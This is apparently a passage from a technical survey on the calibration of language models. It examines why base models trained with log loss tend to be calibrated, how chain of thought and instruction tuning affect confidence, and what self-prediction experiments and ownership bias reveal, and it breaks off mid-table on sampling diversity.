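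Logistic regression can be miscalibrated because it can fit only one shape of curve. Adjusting its forecasts afterward, for example by lowering those near 0.8, would reduce the loss further, but logistic regression cannot fit the adjusted curve. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor's calibration error is small exactly when gentle adjustments of this kind can lower its loss only slightly. A deep network with a little spare depth can usually make such an adjustment itself, so they expect well-trained networks to be calibrated when logistic regression is not.

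Błasiok and colleagues prove calibration for one idealised training procedure. It searches a family of functions for the one that minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the function's complexity. If the family includes the adjusted version of each of its members, and adjusting adds at most one unit of complexity, the calibration error is at most √λ. With λ = 0.0004, the error is at most 0.02. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which takes many small steps towards a lower loss and may stop well short of the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would also make the easy gains available from adjusting, but stress that this conjecture is "informal and speculative".

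*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), a companion paper by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, comes closest to proving the assumption. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall. The theorem covers every group that a network with k nodes could pick out. If a larger network, with n nodes, has the lowest squared error possible for its size, then its calibration error on each of these groups, weighted by the group's size, is at most √α for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 with at most 100,200 exceptional sizes, which is few compared with a range of many billions.

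If an n-node network were miscalibrated on some group, a correction of about k extra nodes would lower its loss by more than α. The lowest achievable loss never rises as networks grow, and it lies between 0 and 1, so k more nodes can lower it by that much at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the network with the lowest loss cannot be miscalibrated in this way. The theorem is about what networks can represent and doesn't cover gradient descent or the amount of training data needed.

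None of this shows that pretraining a real language model captures every easy gain, and there is some evidence that it misses some. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared models' log loss on human text with their entropy, which is a model's average loss on text it generates itself. Entropy per token rises as generated text gets longer, and they found that this error accumulates at a similar rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

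The slope argument applies here as well. If a model's entropy is higher than its log loss on human text, it could lower that loss by making its distribution over whole texts slightly sharper, raising every text's probability to a power just above 1 and rescaling. Pretraining evidently doesn't make this adjustment, likely in part because a model making it token by token would have to estimate how uncertain the rest of the text will be. Cao and colleagues prove that a tool that predicts a text's future entropy can be used to reduce entropy without raising the log loss, which suggests the same difficulty. Their finding counts against any claim that pretraining removes every such fault, but it is compatible with the narrower claim of Nakkiran and colleagues, which covers only adjustments that a model can easily learn.

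The narrower claim would be empty if "easily learned" just meant "whatever pretraining turned out to learn". The LoRA criterion avoids this because researchers can try to train the add-on and see whether it succeeds, without looking at the model's accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with a simplified version of the theorem's condition. Their add-on predicted from the question alone and was not tested at later points in the answer. It also had to predict the model's whole distribution of answers, whereas the theorem needs only the probability of the top class.

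### The argument from hallucination

A simpler argument linking log loss with calibration comes from work on hallucination, in which language models produce plausible but false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines calibration for pieces of information. A model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z, for example one in a million, occur on average in a fraction z of natural text. Like semantic calibration, this definition disregards wording.

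However, this test measures something different from semantic calibration. The model receives no question, and the test compares the probability that the model generates a statement with how often people write it. Semantic calibration compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are right. Suppose one in 100,000 documents is about the length of one river, and the model is 10 per cent confident in the figure it gives. One in a million documents is about the length of a second river, and the model always gives the same figure. The model generates each statement with a probability of one in a million, so the test puts both in the same group. Confidence that is too low for the first river can then cancel confidence that is too high for the second, so a model could pass the test and still be badly calibrated on questions about rivers.

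Kalai and Vempala also assume calibration rather than derive it from training. They prove that a calibrated model must make up some arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern could reveal, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The hallucination rate on such facts is roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the miscalibration and some small terms. If half of the lunch reports appear exactly once, a calibrated model will invent at least about half of the lunches it describes.

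Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, do derive a form of calibration from log loss, using the same kind of slope. They multiply the probability of every string above a certain threshold by a factor s and rescale. At s = 1, the size of the slope equals

δ = | share of the model's own output above the threshold − share of the training text above it |

If δ is not zero, some other value of s would lower the loss. Any model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should therefore end training with a small δ.

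Kalai and colleagues obtain only a weak form of calibration. For questions about people's birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates, the threshold is a probability of 1/364. Suppose a model gives its top date a probability of 0.90 for half of the people and 0.50 for the rest, but is right about 70 per cent of the people in each half. It spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other dates, so only the top date exceeds the threshold. The top dates have an average probability of 0.70, and 70 per cent of them are right, so δ is zero. Yet the model's calibration error is 0.20, because it is overconfident about half of the people and underconfident about the other half. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their condition, with its single threshold, is weaker than ECE. The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues can detect this error because τ can differ at each level of confidence.

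Kalai and colleagues also assume that each fact has only one wording, so they don't need to group answers by meaning, and they deliberately ignore the fact that a model computes its probabilities token by token. The threshold applies to whole strings, so a model would again have to anticipate its own answer to rescale the string probabilities.

Their weak condition is enough for their purpose, which is to show that a base model with a small δ must sometimes be wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect such a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model that never errs, perhaps because it outputs "I don't know" for everything it hasn't memorised, must have a large δ. A semantically calibrated model can also give many false answers.

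### Questions unlike the training text

The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues concerns loss and calibration measured on the same distribution of questions and answers, but nobody pretrains a model on TriviaQA alone. They assume that, because its pretraining text is so large and varied, a base model behaves as if it had been trained on each test set. This is plausible only if both the questions and the way the prompt presents them resemble text in the pretraining data.

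A more careful version of the argument treats the pretraining text as a mixture of parts, such as trivia and mathematics. A model is calibrated on each part separately if and only if it can't lower its loss with adjustments that may differ between parts. Such adjustments are easy to learn only if the model can both tell which part a question belongs to and anticipate its own answer. Trivia questions look very different from math word problems, which may be why a single model can be calibrated on both.

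The theory does not guarantee calibration on groups of questions that a model cannot distinguish from others. The extreme case is the set of questions the model gets wrong. The model is overconfident on all of them, however well calibrated it is overall, and it can't correct this unless it can already identify which answers are wrong.

The popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA raise a different problem, because the theorem counts whatever answer the text gives as correct. If 80 of every 100 passages on some subject repeat a popular mistake, log loss is lowest when the model gives the mistake a probability of 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of what people write. But if the same model were scored against the truth on a set of only such questions, it would have a semantic confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of zero. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test their prediction about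 TruthfulQA.

The theory can still apply to hard questions. Base models were well calibrated even on SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately hard. When asked about obscure facts, a model may scatter its answers, which lowers its confidence along with its accuracy. A popular misconception concentrates the answers on one mistake, so confidence can stay high even though accuracy is low. Kalai and colleagues say the causes of hallucination include errors copied from the training text and questions of an unusual form, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

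This condition makes the theory harder to falsify, because one could attribute miscalibration on any new set of questions to the set being unlike the pretraining text. The TruthfulQA prediction is less open to this objection because Nakkiran and colleagues gave the reason in advance. A stronger test would count how often pretraining documents give each answer to a question and check whether a base model gives the answers in the same proportions, even where most of the documents are wrong.

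### Only the top answer

The theory applies only to the model's most frequent answer, not to its whole distribution over answers. Full calibration would mean that, among questions on which the model gives the same class probabilities, the correct answer falls in each class as often as that class's probability implies. The equivalence with local loss-optimality still holds for this stronger property, but the assumption that the adjustments are easy to learn fails.

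Full calibration requires far more adjustments than calibration of the top class. If confidence is measured in steps of 10 per cent, adjusting the top class's confidence takes only ten numbers, one for each level, but an adjustment for full calibration can depend on the entire distribution. With 20 possible answers and the same steps, there are about 20 million distributions, and each needs its own adjustment for each answer. No model could learn so many corrections from the examples available, and researchers could not collect enough answers to measure whether a model was fully calibrated.

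Nakkiran and colleagues think the theory probably extends to properties between these two. One candidate is calibration on the second most frequent answer, such as Sydney when 20 per cent of replies name it as the capital of Australia. A correction for this answer also needs only one number for each level of its share of replies, so by the same reasoning a base model should be calibrated on it too, if the model can anticipate how often it will give that answer.

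### Image classifiers

Image classifiers also train on log loss, but some of them are severely overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues point out that local loss-optimality on new examples implies calibration, but local loss-optimality on the training examples does not. Earlier image classifiers trained on small datasets until they fitted nearly every example. Once a network labels all its training images correctly, it can always lower its training loss by becoming more confident, regardless of the effect on images it has not seen.

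Developers often accept this because they care more about classification errors than about log loss. Compare two invented classifiers on a yes-or-no task with new images:

| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Trained longer | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The second makes fewer mistakes, so a developer who wants accurate labels would keep it, even though it has higher log loss on new images and is overconfident by nine points.

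According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of language models monitor the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Błasiok and colleagues add that these models are often trained on each piece of data only once, so the training loss is effectively a loss on new text. This would explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. It also implies that training a language model many times over on a small collection of text could make it overconfident, even with log loss. Reward training replaces log loss with a different objective, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after it.

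## Predicting one's own answer, and why chain of thought breaks the match

According to the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer. One problem in their maths prompts is to find how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 624, in 70 per cent of its replies, 312 in 20 per cent (leaving out one friend) and 144 in 10 per cent (counting months instead of weeks). The model meets the condition on this problem if a lightly modified version of it can produce these three percentages without first working through the problem, whether or not 624 is correct.

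Measuring calibration requires correct answers, but checking the condition requires only the questions and the model's own replies. A developer could therefore test it on questions that nobody has answered yet.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee calibration, because the theory also assumes that developers trained the model with log loss and that the questions resemble its training text.

### The adapter experiment

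Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each combination of model and answer style. The three styles were a bare number, a full sentence, and a chain of thought followed by an answer, which gave fifteen results.

The adapters had rank 8, so the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, such an adapter adds 16,000 trainable numbers and leaves the million original weights fixed. An adapter this small can use what the network already computes, but it probably can't add much that is new.

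The team sampled 50 replies to each question from the original model and reduced each reply to its final answer. They then trained the adapter, in one pass over the data, to write that answer immediately after the question. In the chain-of-thought style, the adapter had to skip the reasoning and give the answer that the reasoning would have reached. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had similarly built training data from a model's own samples to teach models to predict whether they knew an answer. Their method needed the correct answers, but this one needed only the original model's answers.

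The team held out 2,000 questions from training and used them to measure the KL divergence between the original model's distribution and each adapter's. This is the adapter's log loss on the model's answers minus the entropy of those answers. In the letter problem, the model's answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. An adapter that predicted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have a log loss of 0.83, so its KL divergence would be about 0.03. An adapter that gave each of the three answers a probability of 0.1 and spread the rest over other numbers would have a KL divergence of 1.5.

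The gap and the original model's calibration error were both large for the chain-of-thought runs and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. Both were small for the remaining combinations, as the theory predicts.

Fifteen points make the evidence look stronger than it is. When a model answers with a bare number, its reply is already the final answer, so the original model produces nearly the right distribution before any adapter training. The five results for that style were therefore unlikely to contradict the theory. Besides differing in predictability, the chain-of-thought runs have longer replies, more accurate answers and worked solutions in the prompt. If any of these differences damaged calibration for a reason unrelated to predictability, the plot would look much the same.

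The five results for sentence answers are more informative, because the adapter had to learn which number the model would put in its sentence. The gap and the calibration error were both small for four of the models and both large for the smallest model. Size alone doesn't explain the exception, since the same model did well on both measures when it answered with bare numbers. But one exception is weak evidence for a general relationship between the gap and calibration error.

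Nakkiran and colleagues also predict calibration only where the gap is small, and they don't rule it out where the gap is large. A base model with a small gap and a large calibration error on ordinary questions would count against them, and they found none. However, every combination with a small gap was of a kind that their survey had already found to be calibrated. They also didn't specify how small a gap must be to count as "easy to learn", and a larger adapter or longer training might have narrowed the gap for chain of thought. A more demanding test would keep one answer style and vary the number of steps in the problem, to see whether the gap and the calibration error rise together.

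### Reasoning before answering

Base models that are well calibrated on maths when they answer at once become underconfident when they reason first. The table below shows how the smECE of three Qwen3 models changed on OpenMathInstruct-2, the harder of the two maths sets. The last column gives the values for their tuned versions.

| Model | Base, answer in a sentence | Base, chain of thought | Tuned, chain of thought |
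|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The base models' calibration errors were at least six times larger with a chain of thought. These models' only training in reasoning came from whatever worked solutions their training text contained, and the prompt showed them five examples. Writing out the reasoning is therefore enough to break calibration, even without reinforcement learning.

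Suppose a base model reasons through 1,000 school problems, and on each one its most frequent answer makes up 65 per cent of the samples. If that answer is right on 950 of the problems, the model is underconfident, with a semantic confidence of 0.65, an accuracy of 0.95 and a calibration error of 0.30.

On most of these problems the model knows how to find the answer but sometimes slips. The letter problem takes three multiplications: 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 52 = 624. If the model gets each one right just under 87 per cent of the time, all three are right in about 65 per cent of attempts. Taking the most frequent answer amounts to a vote, and a vote is more reliable than the attempts it counts. If each attempt is right with probability 0.65, independently of the others, the chance that more than half of them are right is:

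| Attempts | Chance that more than half are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 25 | 94% |
| 50 | 98% |

The right answer can win with even less than half of the votes, because slips in different places usually lead to different wrong numbers.

Voting doesn't correct an error that most attempts share. On the other 50 problems in the invented case, the model might misread the question the same way nearly every time. According to *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), the top share measures agreement, not correctness, because it can be 1 even when every sample is wrong.

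In this case, a randomly drawn reply is right between 62 and 64 per cent of the time, depending on how often the model finds the right answer on those 50 problems. The share of 0.65 is therefore a good estimate of how reliable one attempt is, but not of how reliable the vote is.

With direct answers, repeated sampling adds no new calculation. When a model replies with a bare number, the network processes the question and assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and fifty samples are fifty draws from those same probabilities. The vote only shows which answer already had the highest probability. In a chain of thought, each sample contains its own intermediate results and later steps build on them, so a vote over fifty samples combines fifty separate calculations.

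The miscalibration in the invented case also adds substantially to the log loss. Raising the total probability of the model's top answer from 0.65 to 0.95 would reduce the loss by about 0.26 nats per question, more than ten times the reduction available in the earlier example of a model that was 70 per cent confident and 60 per cent accurate. Pretraining does not remove this loss because the adjustment is hard to make. The model would have to favour, from its first word, the lines of reasoning that end in 624. After "3 × 2 =", for instance, it would have to give "6" more probability than it already does. To reach 95 per cent accuracy, it would need to get each multiplication right about 98.3 per cent of the time. In this example, removing the underconfidence would require the model to get better at arithmetic.

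Nakkiran and colleagues ran the chain-of-thought prompt only on the two maths sets, where the model clearly cannot know many answers until it has done the working. On a trivia question, the model may well have settled on an answer before reasoning aloud, so the theory gives less reason to expect chain of thought to harm calibration there.

Unfinished replies may account for some of the measured underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues left out one result, for the base model Mistral-7B on OpenMathInstruct-2, because the model kept writing until it reached its maximum length. If other models sometimes did the same, and their unfinished replies counted among the fifty replies, the most common answer's share would fall for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. With ten unfinished replies, that share could not exceed 0.80 even if the other forty agreed.

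Work on reasoning models has started to treat the two kinds of reliability separately. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state one confidence before they reason, about whether they can solve the question, and another afterwards, about whether the answer they reached is right. In the letter problem, a sensible confidence before reasoning would be about 0.65, while the confidence afterwards should depend on how that attempt went.

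*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between attempts as a training target because the correct answers need not be known. The paper acknowledges that agreement "is not a correctness probability", but reports that it tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets. A confidence score trained this way would inherit any underconfidence in the share of attempts that agree. If 65 per cent of attempts reach an answer, the score would be about 0.65, even if such answers are right 95 per cent of the time. The score could still rank answers well by how likely they are to be right.

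### Tuned models that reason

Tuned models that used a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K, like the base models, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Part of the difference may arise because confidence can't exceed 1. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the most frequent answer is nearly always right, which leaves little room for overconfidence, and even occasional slips bring that answer's share of the attempts below its accuracy. On the competition problems in OpenMathInstruct-2, a tuned model may give the same wrong answer in most of its attempts, which would make it overconfident.

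The comparison can't show which stage of tuning causes this, because the released models went through different mixtures of supervised, preference and reward training. Controlled training runs are better for isolating the effects of RLVR.

Reasoning can even improve the calibration of a tuned model. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. It measured confidence in two ways. The first was sampled consistency, or how far repeated answers agree, and reasoning lowered its calibration error in all sixteen pairs of model and dataset that allowed the comparison. For Gemma3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, the error on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, fell from 0.521 to 0.268. The second measure was based on token probabilities, and its calibration got worse with reasoning in most cases.

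Different starting points could explain why these results look like the opposite of those for base models. If a model answers too uniformly, reasoning can make its answers more varied between attempts and more accurate, and both changes reduce overconfidence. The same changes make a base model underconfident if it was calibrated to begin with. The Qwen3 models fit this explanation. On the harder maths problems, the tuned versions had calibration errors of about 0.5 when they answered in a sentence, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 when they used a chain of thought.

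A reasoning model's stated confidence can err in a different direction from the share of its attempts that reach the same answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that most of the confidence estimates reasoning models gave were between 90 and 100 per cent. On easier datasets, the models were accurate enough that their overconfidence did not show. A model could therefore state 95 per cent confidence in an answer that only 65 per cent of its attempts reach, and on school maths the stated figure might be closer to its actual accuracy than the share is.

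### Other tests of self-prediction

The adapter experiment needs support from other methods, and the closest test so far had a negative result. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe their own answer distributions in words, for example by writing that the first Australian prime minister was probably Edmund Barton but might have been Andrew Fisher. Three of its authors also worked on the adapter experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

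To score a description, the researchers took a fresh answer from the model, removed one word and asked a second model to fill it in, once given the description and once given fifty sampled answers. The score is the distance between the two sets of predictions, which should match if the description contains the same information as the samples. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions.

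The models could not reliably describe their own distributions. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the scores in thousandths, where lower is better, were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Give one answer, with no summary | 91 |
| Summarise all possible answers | 94 |
| Reason about possible answers, then summarise | 96 |
| Sample 20 answers, then summarise them | 84 |

A single answer is a strong baseline because this model gave the same answer every time to about half the questions, and one answer summarises those cases perfectly. Still, the reasoned summaries often listed answers that the model hardly ever gave. On 36 per cent of questions, they named several answers although all the samples agreed. Four models trained with RLVR did no better, and neither did models that Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The models could summarise the distribution well when given sampled answers, so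 the difficulty was in working out what they would say.

This counts against the idea that a model has ready access to its own answer distribution, but it contradicts the adapter result less than it seems to. Kirchhof and colleagues ran this comparison on tuned models, while the theory concerns base models, and their task was harder. A description has to list the likely answers and give each its proper weight, whereas an adapter writes one short answer at a time and only has to produce each answer with the right frequency. A network could easily produce answers with the right frequencies without being able to describe those frequencies.

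Training seems to matter for self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models fine-tuned to predict it. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has some privileged access to information about itself, which is roughly what the adapter experiment relies on. According to the review, models do have this access, but it probably doesn't involve any explicit awareness of their own processing.

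Models did much worse in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), where they were asked, without training, to predict how often they would show various behaviours in safety evaluations and similar tests. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. When they saw a record of their past behaviour instead, it was 0.19, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The useful information was evidently in the records, and models had no advantage in reading their own.

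These were rates of behaviour rather than distributions of answers, so the result bears only indirectly on calibration. In some of the tests, the models also saw only the beginning of a long sequence of actions. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that such interactions may be hard to forecast from their start, much as the end of a long calculation is hard to forecast from the question.

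## Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning

Developers often release a base model together with a chat model tuned from it. The two share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference in calibration must come from the tuning or from the way researchers prompt the tuned model. Most comparisons find that the tuned model is worse calibrated. Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning causes this, partly because few measured semantic calibration.

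### Sampled answers grouped by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested tuned models the same way as base models, but added explicit instructions about the form of the reply to the tuned models' prompts. Many of the tuned models that answered directly, without a chain of thought, were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has a calibration error equal to the share of questions it gets wrong, which is the largest error an overconfident model can have at that accuracy. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what this limit imposes. A more accurate tuned model may have a smaller error only because its maximum possible error is smaller.

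The winner's curse cannot explain the overconfidence, because it almost vanishes when one answer dominates, as it does in a very overconfident model.

Released chat models have usually been through several kinds of tuning, so the survey can't separate their effects. To do so, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions (SFT), and a version with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because SFT still minimizes log loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and this result doesn't show how much SFT itself harmed calibration.

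#### Long answers to science questions

A large benchmark seems to show the opposite. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the four confidence measures they compared, only answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion, was well calibrated. The other three were a probability the model stated in words, the probability it gave to "true" when asked if its answer was correct, and a score built from token probabilities.

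This is good evidence that agreement between samples remains informative in tuned models that reason at length. It can't show that tuning did no harm, because Müller and colleagues excluded base models from this experiment, judging that these models understood the long-form tasks too poorly.

For the multiple-choice sets, the test also differs from the one Nakkiran and colleagues used. The model judged each option separately, after reasoning about whether it was correct, so a four-option question became four yes-or-no judgements. A model that rejected every option would be right three times in four. On the arithmetic sets, the model had to produce a number, and the researchers grouped the responses by that number, which is much closer to measuring semantic confidence.

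Their main summary statistic can also be high when a model is poorly calibrated. It is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, with every non-empty bin weighted equally. If answers with agreement of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are right 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is overconfident by 20 to 40 points. Müller and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy and judged the two well aligned. But each arithmetic set had only 250 questions, and a bin holding 25 of them, with an accuracy of 70 per cent, has a standard error of about nine points.

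That uncertainty matters because an error of 0.10 could easily go undetected on a small benchmark, and the tuned Qwen3 models in the earlier survey had errors of 0.10 to 0.15 on competition mathematics when they reasoned first. Those errors were far lower than the same models' errors for direct answers. Müller and colleagues say their result extends semantic calibration to harder questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues had found it reliably only in base models that answered directly. The two studies are compatible if reasoning brings tuned models closer to calibration without fully restoring it.

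### Option letters

Most comparisons of base and tuned models use multiple-choice questions and the probability the model assigns to each option's letter, so they measure token calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is the best-known early example. According to Müller and colleagues, it showed that calibration error rose after instruction tuning but did not examine how the distribution of confidences changed.

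In the same year, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned the base model LLaMA-7B themselves, which allowed them to vary the training data and method. They measured calibration in three ways:

- the probability of the next token in ordinary text
- the probability of the first token of a name in text from Wikipedia
- the probability of the option letter on MMLU, a set of four-option questions covering 57 subjects

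None of these groups answers by meaning, although the second tests knowledge of facts.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on equal-sized samples from two instruction datasets. Alpaca consists of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant contains conversations that thousands of volunteers wrote. Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration on all three measures, and Alpaca worsened it more. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had become better at following instructions, but its calibration deteriorated quickly in later passes.

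The growth in calibration error also depended on the training method. With a small LoRA add-on, additional passes often increased the error by only about 0.001, but it grew visibly when Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights.

They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the model already tuned on Alpaca, with a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of replies instead of human judgements. They found no significant further harm. RLHF therefore need not make calibration worse, but the result does not establish that SFT is to blame and preference training is not. The model was already overconfident from Alpaca, and they ran RLHF with LoRA, which had limited the damage from fine-tuning. Full-weight RLHF might have done more harm.

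In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tracked the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B through pretraining, SFT and DPO. The model was significantly overconfident after DPO, which agrees with the Mistral comparison, but they measured calibration on multiple-choice questions.

#### Tuning and the chat template

Researchers usually test a base model with plain text and a tuned model through its chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. A difference between the two could therefore come from the layout instead of the training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing each tuned model on MMLU both with its template and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. The first three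 columns of figures are calibration errors (ECE):

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Share of answers wrong, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
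| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, tuning raised the error by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause. That clearly holds for the Qwen and Gemma models. For Qwen3 4B, almost all of the rise from 0.043 to 0.242 appeared without the template. But for the Llama 8B model the two contributions were about equal, and for the Llama 70B model the template added slightly more (0.029) than tuning did (0.022).

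The last column gives the highest error each tuned model could have, which it would reach if it were completely certain of every answer. The errors of both Gemma models and Qwen3 4B are close to their maximums, so these models were nearly certain of almost every letter they chose. The Llama models' errors are only a little over half their maximums.

This comparison assumes that the errors concern only the letter the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a calculation over all four letters, but their Brier scores are too high for that. When a model is certain of a wrong answer, the squared error is 1 for both the chosen letter and the correct letter and 0 for the other two, which averages 0.5. Qwen3 4B got 27 per cent of answers wrong, so it could score at most 0.135 over all four letters, but its reported score is 0.246.

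Tuning also raised accuracy, by 3.7 points on average without the template and by another 1.1 with it. The tuned models are worse at estimating how often they are right, even though they answer more questions correctly.

#### When all the probability goes to one letter

Müller and colleagues also tested option letters, this time including base models. They found that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question, which they call polarization. Polarization may not show up in a calibration score, because the error stays low if all the confidences are near the model's average accuracy.

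The pattern varied by developer. Mistral's tuned models were an exception and did not polarize. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning and then put nearly all the probability on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and spread the probability more widely, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not disclosed enough to check.

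The Qwen3 result seems to conflict with the table above, where tuning raised the error of Qwen3 4B almost sixfold. The effect of tuning on the calibration of a single-letter answer probably depends on whether the model reasons first. Müller and colleagues read the letter's probability after the model had reasoned, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read it straight after the question.

### Answers that appear to be the model's own

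Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for a reason the template would make models more confident. They gave each model a question and a possible answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer in the model's own turn in one version and in the user's message in the other.

They collected the confidence in three ways. One was the probability of "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The others were a stated percentage and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which they converted to numbers from 0 to 1. This table shows how much higher the confidence and the calibration error were, on average over the six models, when the answer appeared in the model's own turn:

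| Way of asking | Extra confidence | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Choice of phrase | 0.268 | 0.261 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They supplied all four options in turn, including the wrong ones, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer it was judging. The extra confidence came from the answer's position in the conversation. A plausible explanation is that tuning rewards replies consistent with what the assistant has already written, though the experiment does not test this.

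The size of the effect varied widely. For Llama 3.1 70B, the stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Higher confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. Qwen3 4B gave "true" a probability 16 points higher for answers in its own turn, yet its calibration error rose by only 0.002.

Ownership probably doesn't explain the template's whole effect. In the first experiment, the model read the options in the user's message and chose a letter, so it had no earlier answer of its own to favor. When the researchers asked for the probability of "true", adding the template lowered calibration error for three of the six tuned models and raised it for the other three.

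The base models did better than their tuned versions at this kind of self-assessment too, but they did some of it poorly. Gemma 3 4B's error for the probability of "true" rose from 0.021 before tuning to 0.655 afterwards, with the template. Its error for stated percentages was already 0.456 before tuning, so good calibration in a base model's probabilities does not carry over to the percentages it states.

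### How widely the answers vary

Some studies of tuning measure only how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. Their results still bear on semantic confidence, because a model that repeats itself has a high top share.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw one outcome at random from a stated distribution, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. They repeated each request 200 times and compared the results with the target by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A model that always answers A has a distance of (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30 from the 70/30 target.

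The five targets included a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5. A perfect sampler would score about 0.04 on average, because 200 draws rarely match the target exactly. A model that always gave the same most likely answer for each target would score 0.54. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.20 as a base model and 0.54 after tuning, so the tuned version gave the same answer every time.

The most useful comparison uses OLMo-2, a model whose developers published the checkpoints from each stage of training:

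| Stage | Distance from the target distributions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
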